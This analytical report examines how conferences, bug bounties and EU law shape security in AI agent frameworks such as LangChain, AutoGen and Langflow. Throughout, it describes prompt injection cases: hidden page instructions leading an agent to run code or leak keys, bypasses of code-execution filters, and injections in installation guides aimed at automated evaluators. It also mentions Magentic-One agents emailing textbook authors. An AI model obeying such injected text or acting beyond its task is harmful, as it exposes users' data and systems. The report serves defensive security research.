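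Others complied with as little effort as possible. Two junior researchers said they had copied text from other papers or used a language model to write the section. A conference chair reported that almost everyone they had talked to hated the requirement, mainly because of the strict desk rejections. A senior researcher feared that tougher enforcement would lead more authors to use language models to write the section, and compared it to complicated password rules that lead people to reuse passwords. Another thought weak sections were a temporary problem that reviewers could correct.

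The risk raised in the password comparison is real, because organisers can easily detect a missing appendix, but a page of fluent, generic text satisfies the formal rule, and a language model can write one in seconds. The stakeholder analysis makes this somewhat harder, because a reviewer can compare the people it names with the experiment in the paper. Reviewers need time to do this, however, and several interviewees described them as overworked.

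Twenty interviews cannot show how common either response is. People who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part, and few would readily admit that they had ignored the subject. Ben Stock, one of the study's four authors, co-chairs USENIX Security 2026, whose rules the study discusses. The lead author, a doctoral researcher, conducted the interviews without the principal investigator, which should have made frank criticism easier.

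Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the section mandatory but letting authors use a short checklist to decide whether they need a full discussion. Several interviewees suggested a template like NeurIPS's. A template would reduce accidental desk rejections, but the blank reasons and contradictory answers in the ACL checklists suggest that it wouldn't by itself stop authors from filling it in carelessly.

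### What an agent framework paper would have to add

Most framework papers go to machine-learning conferences, so these rules don't apply to them. Many would not qualify for USENIX Security, which may reject papers without a clear application to security or privacy and excludes work that mainly improves a machine-learning system's capabilities. A paper like MetaGPT's, which reports better results on programming tasks, would need a security contribution before reviewers considered its threat model.

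Suppose the developers of the page-summarising framework from the first section add an approval step, claim that it stops hidden instructions from running code, and submit this work as a security paper. The table sketches what the 2026 rules would require them to write.

| Requirement | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Threat model: attacker | Someone who can edit a web page but has no account on the user's computer |
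| Threat model: parts open to attack | The page text, the output of the Python tool, and the screen on which the user approves commands |
| Threat model: generality | Whether the attack works with other models, tools and frameworks |
| Threat model: practicality | How many attempts the attacker needs, and how much they must know about the agent |
| Ethics: stakeholders | Users, people whose data is on users' computers, website owners, maintainers of similar frameworks, and attackers who read the paper |
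| Ethics: impacts | Users could lose their keys; attackers could reuse the published prompts |
| Ethics: mitigations | A sandbox by default, tests on the team's own pages, and private reports to affected maintainers |
| Ethics: decision | Why the benefit of publishing outweighs the harm that remains |

The first two rows cover what the earlier framework papers left out. Addressing the rows on generality and practicality would also strengthen the attack test in the Magentic-UI paper.

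The stakeholder analysis overlaps with the threat model more than a conventional ethics statement does. In *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) list 13 kinds of stakeholder, including end users, adversaries, and technologists who adopt the work and inherit its harms. They argue that identifying stakeholders can help researchers work out a system's boundaries, trust assumptions and potential attackers. An author who has to describe the remaining harm to users would struggle to omit that the framework runs Python with the user's permissions.

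An author could still fill the ethics appendix by naming "users" and "attackers" and advising caution, without stating which component decides to run code. The appendix is therefore a useful prompt for a threat model but a poor substitute for one.

The rules would also affect the experiments. USENIX expects researchers who test live services to analyse the possible harm to the provider and its other users, and to justify their method. If the Magentic-One team had submitted its work there, its stakeholder analysis should have included the textbook authors whom its agents tried to email. Liu and colleagues would have needed a similar justification for their search for code-execution flaws, which included attacks on 51 web applications.

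Disclosing a prompt injection vulnerability would be less straightforward than disclosing an ordinary bug. USENIX expects researchers to report vulnerabilities as soon as they find them, unless they can make a convincing case for waiting. But LangChain and OpenClaw decline reports that involve prompt injection alone, so a researcher could follow USENIX's rule and still have the report closed without a fix. USENIX also tells authors to state whom they informed and what happened, so the refusal would appear in the paper, where developers choosing a framework could read it.

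## Do rules work better when a reviewer can check compliance?

The evidence suggests that rules work better when a reviewer can check compliance, but mostly for what the reviewer checks. In 2025, USENIX Security told authors it could reject their papers if they neither shared their artifacts (the code, data and other materials behind the research) nor justified keeping them private. The number of artifacts its evaluators confirmed as available rose from 142 to 394 in a year. The number they confirmed to work rose much less, from 126 to 204, and that check is still optional.

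Code sharing is a good test case because outsiders can count how many links to code work. Judging whether an author thought hard about a broader-impact statement requires interpretation.

### NeurIPS asked for code but did not require it

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced three measures to make research easier to reproduce, so that other people could get similar results from the same code and data. It expected researchers to release their code if their accepted paper included experiments on a new algorithm, but did not require this. It made all authors fill in a checklist about their methods and results. It also invited volunteers to try to reproduce accepted papers.

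Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that 74.4% of papers came with code in their final version, up from less than 50% the year before. This large increase happened with almost no enforcement, since authors could comply after acceptance and the policy set no penalty for those who didn't.

The NeurIPS policy may not have caused all of the increase in code sharing. ICML, held six months earlier, reached 67% by encouraging authors to share code and telling them that it would count in decisions. The checklist and the volunteers could also have prompted some NeurIPS authors to publish their code. Submissions to NeurIPS grew by nearly 40% that year, so the group of authors also differed from the previous year's. The comparison with ICML suggests that code sharing was already becoming more common and that the NeurIPS policy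 added a few percentage points, but one earlier conference is weak evidence for that estimate.

Authors' answers in the programme also differed from what reviewers saw. About 40% of authors reported providing code when they first submitted. At least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those submissions, or about 29% of all submissions. Some reviewers may have missed a link. In a survey at the end of the process, reviewers reported 5,298 cases in which code was available, and they had looked at it in 2,255 of them.

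Companies had objected that their software was proprietary. Many authors from industry withheld their code at first, but most reported supplying it by the final deadline. That is encouraging for agent frameworks, since companies develop many of them. However, Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers.

### Voluntary checks at security conferences

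Security conferences set up committees to examine artifacts after a paper's acceptance. Authors could earn badges for artifacts that were available, worked, or reproduced the paper's main results. USENIX Security began this in 2020, and in its call for 2022 it still only "encouraged" authors to take part.

*How Transparent is Usable Privacy and Security Research?* (Klemmer, Schmüser et al., 2025) cites an earlier study as showing that artifact evaluation committees had no significant effect on whether researchers shared the artifacts from their machine-learning security papers. That study, *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu et al., 2023), covers 744 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Of these, 298 (40%) provided code, and the team got 44% of that code to run after spending up to an hour on each.

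To test the committees' effect, Olszewski and colleagues compared the share of papers with code before 2020 with the share from 2020 onwards. They shuffled the data 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a larger difference. This happened in 6.8% of the shuffles ($p = 0.068$), so they found no statistically significant change.

This is weak evidence that the committees made no difference. Only USENIX Security had a committee in those years, but the test appears to combine all four conferences, which would dilute any effect. The description also suggests that the team shuffled yearly figures, seven from before 2020 and three from after. There are only

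$$\binom{10}{3} = 120$$

ways to choose three years out of ten. Even if 2020, 2021 and 2022 had been the three best years, the p-value would have been about 1/120, or 0.008. The study treats only values below 0.005 as beginning to indicate significance, so on this reading the test could not have passed its own threshold.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) also overstates the finding, citing it as showing no significant improvement in whether artifacts work. Olszewski and colleagues had too few cases to test that. They noticed that artifacts that had gone through the USENIX committee worked more often, but authors with working code were probably more willing to volunteer.

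*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, has a better comparison. It covers 2,009 papers from four smaller conferences between 2013 and 2023. ACSAC and WiSec introduced committees to review artifacts in 2017, while AsiaCCS and EuroS&P had none. ACSAC did best, with artifacts for 36% of its papers, and over 90% of those artifacts went through its committee. WiSec, despite its committee, did no better than the two conferences without one.

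Those totals include four years before either committee existed, so they cannot isolate the committees' effect. But they suggest that setting up a committee achieves little if few authors use it. Klemmer and colleagues similarly found no effect of artifact evaluation in a sample of 200 papers on the human side of security. Their test is less direct because the committees' instructions mostly concern software and data, while many of those papers rely on questionnaires and interview guides.

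### USENIX Security made sharing compulsory

Under a new policy in 2025, USENIX Security expected authors to share their artifacts by default and to justify anything they withheld. It could reject papers that broke the rule and bar authors from later submission cycles for serious violations, such as promising artifacts and never releasing them.

Under the 2026 version, authors must provide the artifacts earlier, when they submit the paper, and USENIX tells reviewers to use them in judging it. After conditionally accepting a paper, the committee checks that everything promised is available on a permanent archive. A link to GitHub no longer qualifies, because authors can delete or change what is there.

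Authors can still withhold material, such as interview transcripts or an attack that has no defence yet, for reasons such as ethics or licensing. The reviewers decide whether the reason is good enough. If they reject it, USENIX says the authors must submit the artifacts or lose the paper. Someone who can't release a company's dataset still has to release the code.

The yearly counts come from *USENIX Security*, a statistics page of the ReproDB project, which collects artifact evaluation results.

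| Artifacts at USENIX Security | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as available | 142 | 394 | 177% |
| Confirmed to work | 126 | 204 | 62% |
| Main results reproduced | 99 | 150 | 52% |

A larger conference could also produce larger counts, but ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security* reports that participation more than doubled in a single year and calls such mandates the strongest lever. At NDSS, where authors choose which badges to request, ReproDB's *Security Conferences* page lists 38 evaluated artifacts in 2024 and 63 in 2025, an increase of 66%. Artifact evaluation was therefore growing elsewhere too, but more slowly.

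The share of available artifacts that evaluators also confirmed to work fell from 89% in 2024 to 52% in 2025. The authors in 2024 were volunteers, and the 2025 rule brought in many who would not have volunteered, so the drop doesn't mean that code got worse. Some of their unconfirmed artifacts may work, since the committee tests this only if authors ask. Still, many authors did only what the rule required.

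The counts also overstate how much code sharing increased. Before 2025, an author could put code on GitHub without submitting it to the committee, and that paper would be missing from the 142. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* by searching nearly 9,000 papers directly for links to artifacts. They found that sharing had risen steadily over 25 years and that recent policy changes did not consistently bring further increases, though the changes did coincide with clear moves to more stable hosting.

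The USENIX rule fits that pattern, since it specifies the kind of archive that authors must use. Loose hosting rules can lead to broken links. *The goals of artifact evaluation* reports that 16 of 53 artifact links from ACSAC 2024 no longer worked. ACSAC had accepted almost any address, including personal websites. Only one of 380 links from USENIX Security 2025 was broken, but nearly all of USENIX's older links also still worked.

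USENIX does not seem to have published how many papers it rejected under the policy or how many excuses its reviewers accepted. Without those figures, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the threat of rejection and how much from the clear instruction to share.

### Security sections in internet standards

The rule closest to a compulsory threat model comes from internet standards. RFCs, the numbered documents that specify email and other internet protocols, must each include a "Security Considerations" section. In the official guidance, *Security Considerations Guidelines* (RFC 3552), Rescorla and Korver (2003) write that the section is meant to make authors consider security while they design a protocol and to inform readers of the relevant risks. They also acknowledge that these sections had historically been "relatively weak" despite the requirement.

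A group of security specialists called the security directorate reviews every document on its way to the steering group that approves specifications. In one such review, Atkins (2018) warns that if editors ignore a comment, the directors of the relevant technical area may raise it again in their own review. An unresolved objection can hold up a document, so editors have a reason to respond.

The published reviews show that reviewers do check documents, but not how much the checks improve the protocols. Atkins found the document ready to publish and pointed out only a stray reference. Ladd (2022), in *Last Call Review of draft-kucherawy-bcp97bis-03*, also rated a document ready. Two reviews can't represent the whole process, and a clean review could mean that the authors were careful or that the reviewer missed something.

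Nobody seems to have measured the requirement's effect. A study is possible because drafts have version numbers and the reviews are public. Researchers could compare each draft before and after its security review, and count how often the authors changed the protocol and how often they only reworded the security section.

*draft-klensin-rfc2821-security*, an IETF draft by one participant in the standards process, argues that the effect of writing and reviewing a security section depends on timing. The work is unlikely to change a protocol as widely used as SMTP, which carries email, though the analysis may help people who run mail servers. In other cases, according to the draft, it can significantly improve the protocol. This is a reason to ask about an agent framework's defaults before release, when changing them will not break other people's applications.

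### The rules compared

| Rule | What authors must provide | Who checks | Cost of failure | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 impact statement | A section on effects on society | Reviewers | None by itself | More text, little evidence of changed research |
| NeurIPS 2019 checklist | Answers about methods and results | Reviewers, if they choose | None reported for a "no" | 34% of reviewers found it useful |
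| NeurIPS 2019 code policy | Code, expected but not required | Reviewers noted whether it came with the submission | None | Sharing rose to 74.4%, for several possible reasons |
| Voluntary artifact evaluation | Artifacts, if authors choose | A committee | No badge | No significant change in availability |
| USENIX Security open-science policy | Permanent public artifacts or a justification | Reviewers and a committee | Rejection | Far more confirmed artifacts; unclear effect on total sharing |
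| USENIX Security ethics appendix | Up to one page of analysis | Reviewers and chairs | Rejection | No count from before and after |
| Internet standards | A Security Considerations section | Security directorate and area directors | Delay or further changes | Apparently unmeasured |

The comparison does not show which part of enforcement matters most, because USENIX introduced a compulsory rule, a check of every accepted paper and a penalty in the same year. The NeurIPS code policy also shows that a practice can spread without a penalty, at least when it makes authors look good. Papers submitted with code tended to get higher review scores, though stronger research teams may also be more likely to share code.

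Penalties work best when it is clear whether someone followed the rule. The committee can check within minutes whether an artifact is on a permanent archive, and two evaluators should agree. Internet standards and the ethics appendix also have checkers and penalties, but the checkers have to judge whether the text is good enough.

### A checkable rule for agent frameworks

A conference could add a short security statement to artifact evaluation for any paper that releases a framework that can run code or change files. Authors would fill it out for one named version of the framework with its default settings.

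| What authors would state | How an evaluator could check it |
|---|---|
| Whether model-written code runs in a sandbox by default, and which files, keys and websites it can reach | Install the framework, plant a fake key, and run a script that tries to read the key and send it to a test server |
| Which actions run by default without the user's approval | Trigger one action of each kind and see whether the framework asks |
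| Which tools bring in text from outside | Compare the list with the tools in the code |
| A private address for vulnerability reports, and the kinds of report the maintainers decline | Send a test message and read the policy |
| Any prompt injection tests, with the attacks, model and results, or "not tested" | Rerun a few of the attacks |

An evaluator can run the sandbox check without fooling a model, by passing the script directly to the framework's code tool as if the model had written it. In the page-summarising framework from the first section, the script would read the fake key and send it off within seconds. The authors could not then claim that a sandbox protects users by default.

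Running the software would also catch mistakes that a reviewer could miss by reading alone. OpenClaw's documents disagree about whether its sandbox is on by default, and a fresh installation would show which is right. An evaluator who tried the AutoGPT Platform's "disabled" block would have found that it still ran.

A conference should accept "no sandbox" as an answer and penalize only missing or false answers. If it rejected papers for admitting a weakness, authors would have a reason to describe the weakness vaguely, as critics fear they do in broader-impact statements. A disclosure rule is weaker than a minimum security standard, since authors could release an unsafe default as long as they disclosed it. But it suits a library such as LangChain, whose maintainers can't know what developers will connect to it, and it would give developers the warning that most of the early framework papers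 left out.

The best time to ask is at submission, as USENIX now does for artifacts, because authors who find that their script can read the fake key could still change the default before many people install the framework.

### Cost, box-ticking and insecure code

Checking artifacts can take a lot of time. Olszewski and colleagues estimate that their 2023 study took eight person-years and more than 10,000 hours of computing time. The proposed security check would take much less, because evaluators would not have to train models or reproduce benchmark scores. If a conference accepted 40 papers that release agent frameworks, and two evaluators spent two hours on each, the total would be 160 hours, or about four weeks' work for one person. A large conference could manage that, although the work would fall on volunteers.

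Automation could reduce the work. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes a toolkit that uses language models to help evaluators. Its developers tested it on the papers that Olszewski and colleagues had checked by hand. An automated evaluator would need protection because it would read instructions and run code from strangers. Authors could hide a prompt injection in the installation guide to get a favourable result.

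Box-ticking is harder to prevent. *The goals of artifact evaluation*, written by an evaluator, reports that some artifacts got positive evaluations because they passed every listed check, even though their code was badly written, largely undocumented and painful to reuse. Framework authors could likewise ship a strict default and tell readers to switch it off in the first line of the tutorial. So evaluators should follow the tutorial when they install the software, because most new users will too.

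The larger objection is that shared code is not necessarily secure. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow (2026) scanned 1,388 artifacts published between 2023 and 2025 at the four leading security conferences. The scanners flagged 132,431 possible problems. Rani and Rossow judged 44.8% of the findings they reviewed to be relevant to security, meaning that they posed a plausible risk in some realistic use. This doesn't mean that 44.8% of the artifacts were risky, or that anyone carried out an attack. Still, the people who wrote this code were mostly security researchers, whom one would expect to be more careful than average.

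One artifact inserted a user-supplied address into a shell command. This was harmless in the original experiment, where the researchers chose the addresses, but if a developer put the same code behind a public website, a visitor could add their own commands. Rani and Rossow note that artifact evaluation does not look for such problems. USENIX's mandatory check could not find them either, because the "available" badge has no requirements for functionality, correctness or documentation, according to USENIX's *Badges* page.

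The proposed statement would show whether generated code can reach a user's keys, but not whether the framework mishandles saved data, as LangChain did. A scanner could find some of those mistakes, but it would also raise many false alarms. Rani and Rossow built a tool that uses a language model to sort such warnings, and it separated security problems from other findings with 94.4% accuracy.

Permanent archiving also creates a conflict, because it preserves the exact code behind a result, including any vulnerability that someone finds later. Unless the authors add a corrected version and a clear warning, people can keep downloading the flawed one.

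Any check at publication also goes out of date. ISI's *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse* describes artifact evaluation as valuable evidence that materials worked near the time of publication. Agent frameworks can change every week. An evaluator who tested the first release of Auto-GPT could not have found the workspace escape, because a later update introduced it. The maintainers would have to repeat the sandbox test before each release, after the conference had lost most of its influence over them.

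## What has changed frameworks' security outside peer review?

Public vulnerability reports have the best-documented effect on agent frameworks' security. In July 2023, LangChain moved its riskiest components into a separate package and gave the published flaws as a reason. Bounties have brought in more reports but are harder to connect to safer defaults. The European Union's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, so they have had little time to change anything.

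### LangChain moved its risky components

By July 2023, LangChain users were receiving security alerts about the framework. The GitHub alert that prompted *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* concerned PALChain, a component that answers questions by having the model write a Python program and then running it.

In a GitHub discussion that month, LangChain announced that it would move every chain and agent that ran arbitrary Python or database queries out of its core package. It listed removing any CVEs from the core as one benefit. The pull request that made the change, *remove CVEs* (Chase, 2023), lists four known vulnerabilities, two of them in PALChain.

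This is strong evidence that public reports prompted the move. In a blog post on 31 July, LangChain also thanked NVIDIA's team and three other people by name for their help. But the company wanted a slimmer core as well, and it hoped the new package would speed up the acceptance of experimental features, which had been slow. The move therefore made the core safer while making it easier to add risky features.

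The pull request specified "Zero changes to functionality", so the move protected only developers who installed the core package alone. It also broke existing applications. LangChain gave people a week to migrate, and one developer building a database agent wrote that the import had stopped working and asked for a workaround.

LangChain responded to Cyata's report in December 2025 by tightening its defaults, which changed how the software behaved for everyone who updated, including people who never read the advisory.

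### AutoGen's switch to Docker

AutoGen's change is harder to attribute. AutoGen's developers said in the release notes for version 0.2.7 that code would soon run in Docker by default, and they listed this as a breaking change in version 0.2.8. *Code execution in docker*, their announcement of 23 January 2024, says that people running AutoGen outside Docker, particularly new users, could easily overlook the risks of code execution.

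The announcement cites no CVE or outside report, so an outside cause is only an inference from the dates. The change came a few months after the first LLMSmith paper described code-execution flaws in other frameworks, and the developers may have been reacting to those flaws. They may equally have been acting on the warning in AutoGen's own paper or on complaints from users.

The developers also acknowledged that "not everyone is concerned about this", especially when trying AutoGen for the first time, and they let users turn Docker off for one agent, or for all agents with a single environment variable. AutoGen's README announced the new default, but its quick-start example switched Docker off. Anyone who copied that example would have run model-written code directly on their own machine, as before.

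### How huntr paid for flaws

Huntr was the main bounty platform for open-source AI software until mid-2026. It paid researchers who found flaws and maintainers who fixed them. A September 2025 copy of Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* describes four stages.

1. A researcher submits a private report with a working demonstration.
2. Huntr invites the maintainers to confirm or reject it. If they don't respond, huntr's own staff decide within 45 days.
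3. Once someone has confirmed the flaw, the researcher gets a bounty and the flaw gets a CVE where applicable. Whoever fixes it gets a bounty too.
4. Huntr publishes the report 90 days after its submission, unless the maintainers ask for a reasonable extension.

The bounty platform Huntr first covered open-source software of all kinds. It turned to AI after the security company Protect AI bought it in 2023, and then offered up to ten times the usual bounty for flaws that let an attacker read or change models or training data.

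Payments on this scale affect what people look for. Huntr supplied most of the vulnerabilities in the supply-chain study by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, and its rules gave researchers less reason to examine agent frameworks. Huntr usually treated command injection in a locally installed library as merely informative, unless attackers could exploit it remotely or applications on the internet commonly used the library. Many agent frameworks are libraries, whereas a chat interface is a server that strangers may be able to access. This may partly explain why the study found more flaws per project in chat interfaces.

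### Sooner found, later published

A bounty can help people find a flaw sooner, but it can also delay publication. Suppose that without a bounty nobody would examine a framework until day 300, when a researcher would find a flaw and publish it. With a bounty, someone might find the flaw on day 60 and keep quiet for 90 days, so the public would read about it on day 150. That would halve the time to the first public report. If someone would have published the flaw on day 60 anyway, the bounty would only delay publication by 90 days.

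No study seems to have measured which of these is more common. In a conference poster on 6,427 huntr reports, Ayala and Garcia (2025) found that reports on AI software took an average of 85.7 days to review, longer than reports on other software.

Paying for fixes did not guarantee them. Of the AI vulnerabilities with a severity rating, 49.5% remained unfixed after disclosure, compared with 0.3% of those in other software. Ayala and Garcia attribute the gap to the difficulty of patching AI software, but their results are preliminary. The AI reports also date from September 2023 to February 2025 and the others from 2021 to 2023, so maintainers had more time to fix the older flaws.

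Warnings also failed to reach some users. Of the AI flaws with CVE numbers, 44.4% were missing from the US national vulnerability database, which many alert services depend on. A developer who relied on these alerts could miss a flaw that huntr had already paid for and published.

Huntr stopped accepting reports on open-source projects on 30 June 2026 and now runs contests in which people attack AI agents in environments it controls. It said a major reason for the change was to relieve maintainers of the heavy burden of sorting reports. Any report still unprocessed on 31 July stays private and earns no bounty, though some of these may describe real flaws. With a 90-day delay before publication, huntr's last reports would mostly have appeared by the end of September. A fall in AI advisories after that would not by itself show that the software had become safer.

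### The US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 22-01, issued in November 2021, requires US civilian federal agencies to fix every flaw in CISA's catalogue that is present on their systems by the date in the flaw's entry. If no fix or workaround is available, they must stop using the product. The directive does not bind private companies or the software's maintainers, although CISA urges everyone to prioritize the listed flaws.

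CISA listed the Langflow flaw on 5 May 2025 and gave agencies until 26 May to address it. Langflow had already released the fixed version, so the listing can't have caused the fix. CISA lists a flaw only if agencies can do something about it, so a listing mostly puts pressure on people who have not yet updated.

CISA's catalogue covers little of the risk in agent frameworks, because a listing also requires evidence of a real attack. Radical Notion's *langchain langchain-experimental Vulnerabilities*, which aggregates vulnerability records, lists four CVEs since 2024 for the package that LangChain moved its risky code into. Their average severity is 9.0 out of 10, and none is in the catalogue.

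### Europe's reporting duties

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Article 14 requires manufacturers to notify a national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, when they learn of an actively exploited vulnerability in their product or a severe security incident.

Clewline's practical guide *Article 14 Vulnerability Reporting* sets out the deadlines for reporting an exploited vulnerability. The manufacturer has 24 hours from becoming aware of it to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available.

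Suppose a company sells an assistant built on Langflow and learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are using a Langflow flaw against its customers. It must send the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It can't wait for Langflow's maintainers, because the duty covers any exploited vulnerability in the company's own product.

The duty also covers products that were on sale before it began, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains in its summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. But manufacturers don't have to search their old products for flaws, because the duty depends on what they know.

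Open-source projects have lighter duties or none. According to the European Commission, the manufacturers' rules generally don't cover software that its makers don't monetise, and people who contribute code to someone else's project are exempt. The Act also creates a category of "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security group, suggests as a rule of thumb that manufacturers look after the versions they sell for profit, while stewards and volunteers look after the underlying project.

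| Who | Likely position under the Act | Duty to report exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Company selling an assistant built on an open-source framework | Manufacturer | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Company giving away a framework and selling a separate service | Depends on whether it monetises the framework; otherwise probably a steward | As a manufacturer or as a steward |
| Foundation supporting a framework that companies use | Steward | To the extent that it helps develop the software |
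| Volunteer maintaining a framework without monetising it | Neither | None |
| Contributor to someone else's framework | Exempt | None |

LangChain could belong in the second row because it publishes a free library and sells LangSmith, a platform for debugging agents. The recitals reproduced with Article 24, *Obligations of open-source software stewards*, suggest that regular releases or manufacturer funding alone would not make a free library commercial. It is less clear how they apply to a company whose free library brings customers to its paid platform.

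On a plain reading of the EU Cyber Resilience Act, stewards don't have to start reporting until 11 December 2027. Their duties come from Article 24, which applies only from that date under Article 71, *Entry into force and application*. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a government page updated on 11 September 2026, could suggest otherwise because it states that "all entities" must now report. Stewards must also adopt a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they face no administrative fines.

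The reporting duty could encourage safer defaults without requiring them. A company that might have to explain an attack within a day has a reason to choose a framework that makes attacks less likely. The product rules that apply from December 2027 directly require manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks and ship products with secure default settings. A company selling an agent would then have to analyze much of what a threat model covers, even if the underlying framework came with no such analysis.

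Nobody seems to have documented a framework that changed its code because of the Act. Reports under the Act go to the authorities, so outsiders cannot easily count them. It is also unclear how the Act will treat an attack that relies on prompt injection alone. The Act defines a vulnerability to include any weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broader than what LangChain or OpenClaw accept as a reportable flaw.

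### What maintainers can handle

All these pressures depend on someone, possibly a volunteer, reading reports and writing fixes. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used open-source projects, used to look at huntr reports as a courtesy, even though they bypassed its own reporting process. Its security team explains in *huntr.com discontinued* that it stopped because "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Most reports reaching Apache now involve a language model in some way, and the team found those from huntr especially "sloppy". Researchers can still report through Apache's official process, which pays nothing.

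The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on a huge number of devices, ended their bug bounty in January 2026. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu et al., 2026) reports that fewer than 5% of submissions to it were real vulnerabilities. By April the share had recovered to about 16%, and by October curl's maintainer described the problem as "high volume, high quality". The higher share of real reports is better for curl's users but may be no easier for its maintainers, because they can close a false report once they have refuted it, while a real one also needs a fix, a test and a release.

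The study also examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects, some of them agent frameworks. The share of reports that visibly involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Maintainers confirmed a growing share of the AI-involved reports on which they reached a verdict, with an increase of about five percentage points a quarter.

Reports in which AI had helped reproduce the bug had 2.25 times the odds of being valid, while AI help with the writing made no clear difference. But maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproduction steps and test programs, compared with 5.1% of others. A maintainer may need an hour to find out that the demonstration in a polished report doesn't work.

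Liu and colleagues then submitted 53 reports of AI-found bugs, following their own advice on checking claims and supplying a working test. Maintainers confirmed 37 and rejected two, and the rest had no clear verdict. This suggests that the flood is partly due to how people report bugs. But the researchers were trying to show that their advice worked, and someone chasing a bounty has less reason to spend time on checks.

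The figures cover all kinds of bugs in public trackers, whereas researchers usually report security flaws privately. The sample also excludes projects with more than 4,000 issues since January 2024, except the Linux kernel, so it may miss some of the most overloaded maintainers. AI can also help maintainers. The share of their replies that visibly involved AI rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 3.4% in 2026, mostly for investigating code and suggesting fixes.

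### Fixes that left the design in place

Even a fix released promptly may not work. In another version of their supply-chain study, Wang, Zhao and colleagues examined the 300 vulnerabilities that had a fix available. Twenty-four of the fixes (8%) were ineffective and led to 34 further vulnerabilities. The true failure rate is probably higher, because a fix counts as ineffective only after someone has published a way around it.

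One LlamaIndex component answered questions about tables by running Python code that a language model had written. After a researcher showed that a malicious prompt could make the component run system commands, the developers blocked code containing certain patterns, such as underscores in variable names. Attackers could get round the block by writing code without underscores, and the project received a second CVE.

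PALChain had the same problem after LangChain moved it. LangChain tried to fix the flaw behind the GitHub alert by prohibiting certain operations in the generated code. On 9 October 2023, ten weeks after LangChain announced the move, OSV's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) recorded a way round that fix, using a Python import function it did not prohibit. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* (2026) describes a way round the next fix too, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The record is from June 2026, but the affected versions are much older.

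Each repair stopped a known attack, but the component still ran whatever Python the model produced. Python offers many ways to reach the same dangerous function, so an attacker needs only one that is missing from the developers' list of forbidden ones. AutoGen's default of running code in a Docker container doesn't depend on such a list. The code is unrestricted inside the container, and developers still have to control which files, keys and network connections the container can reach.
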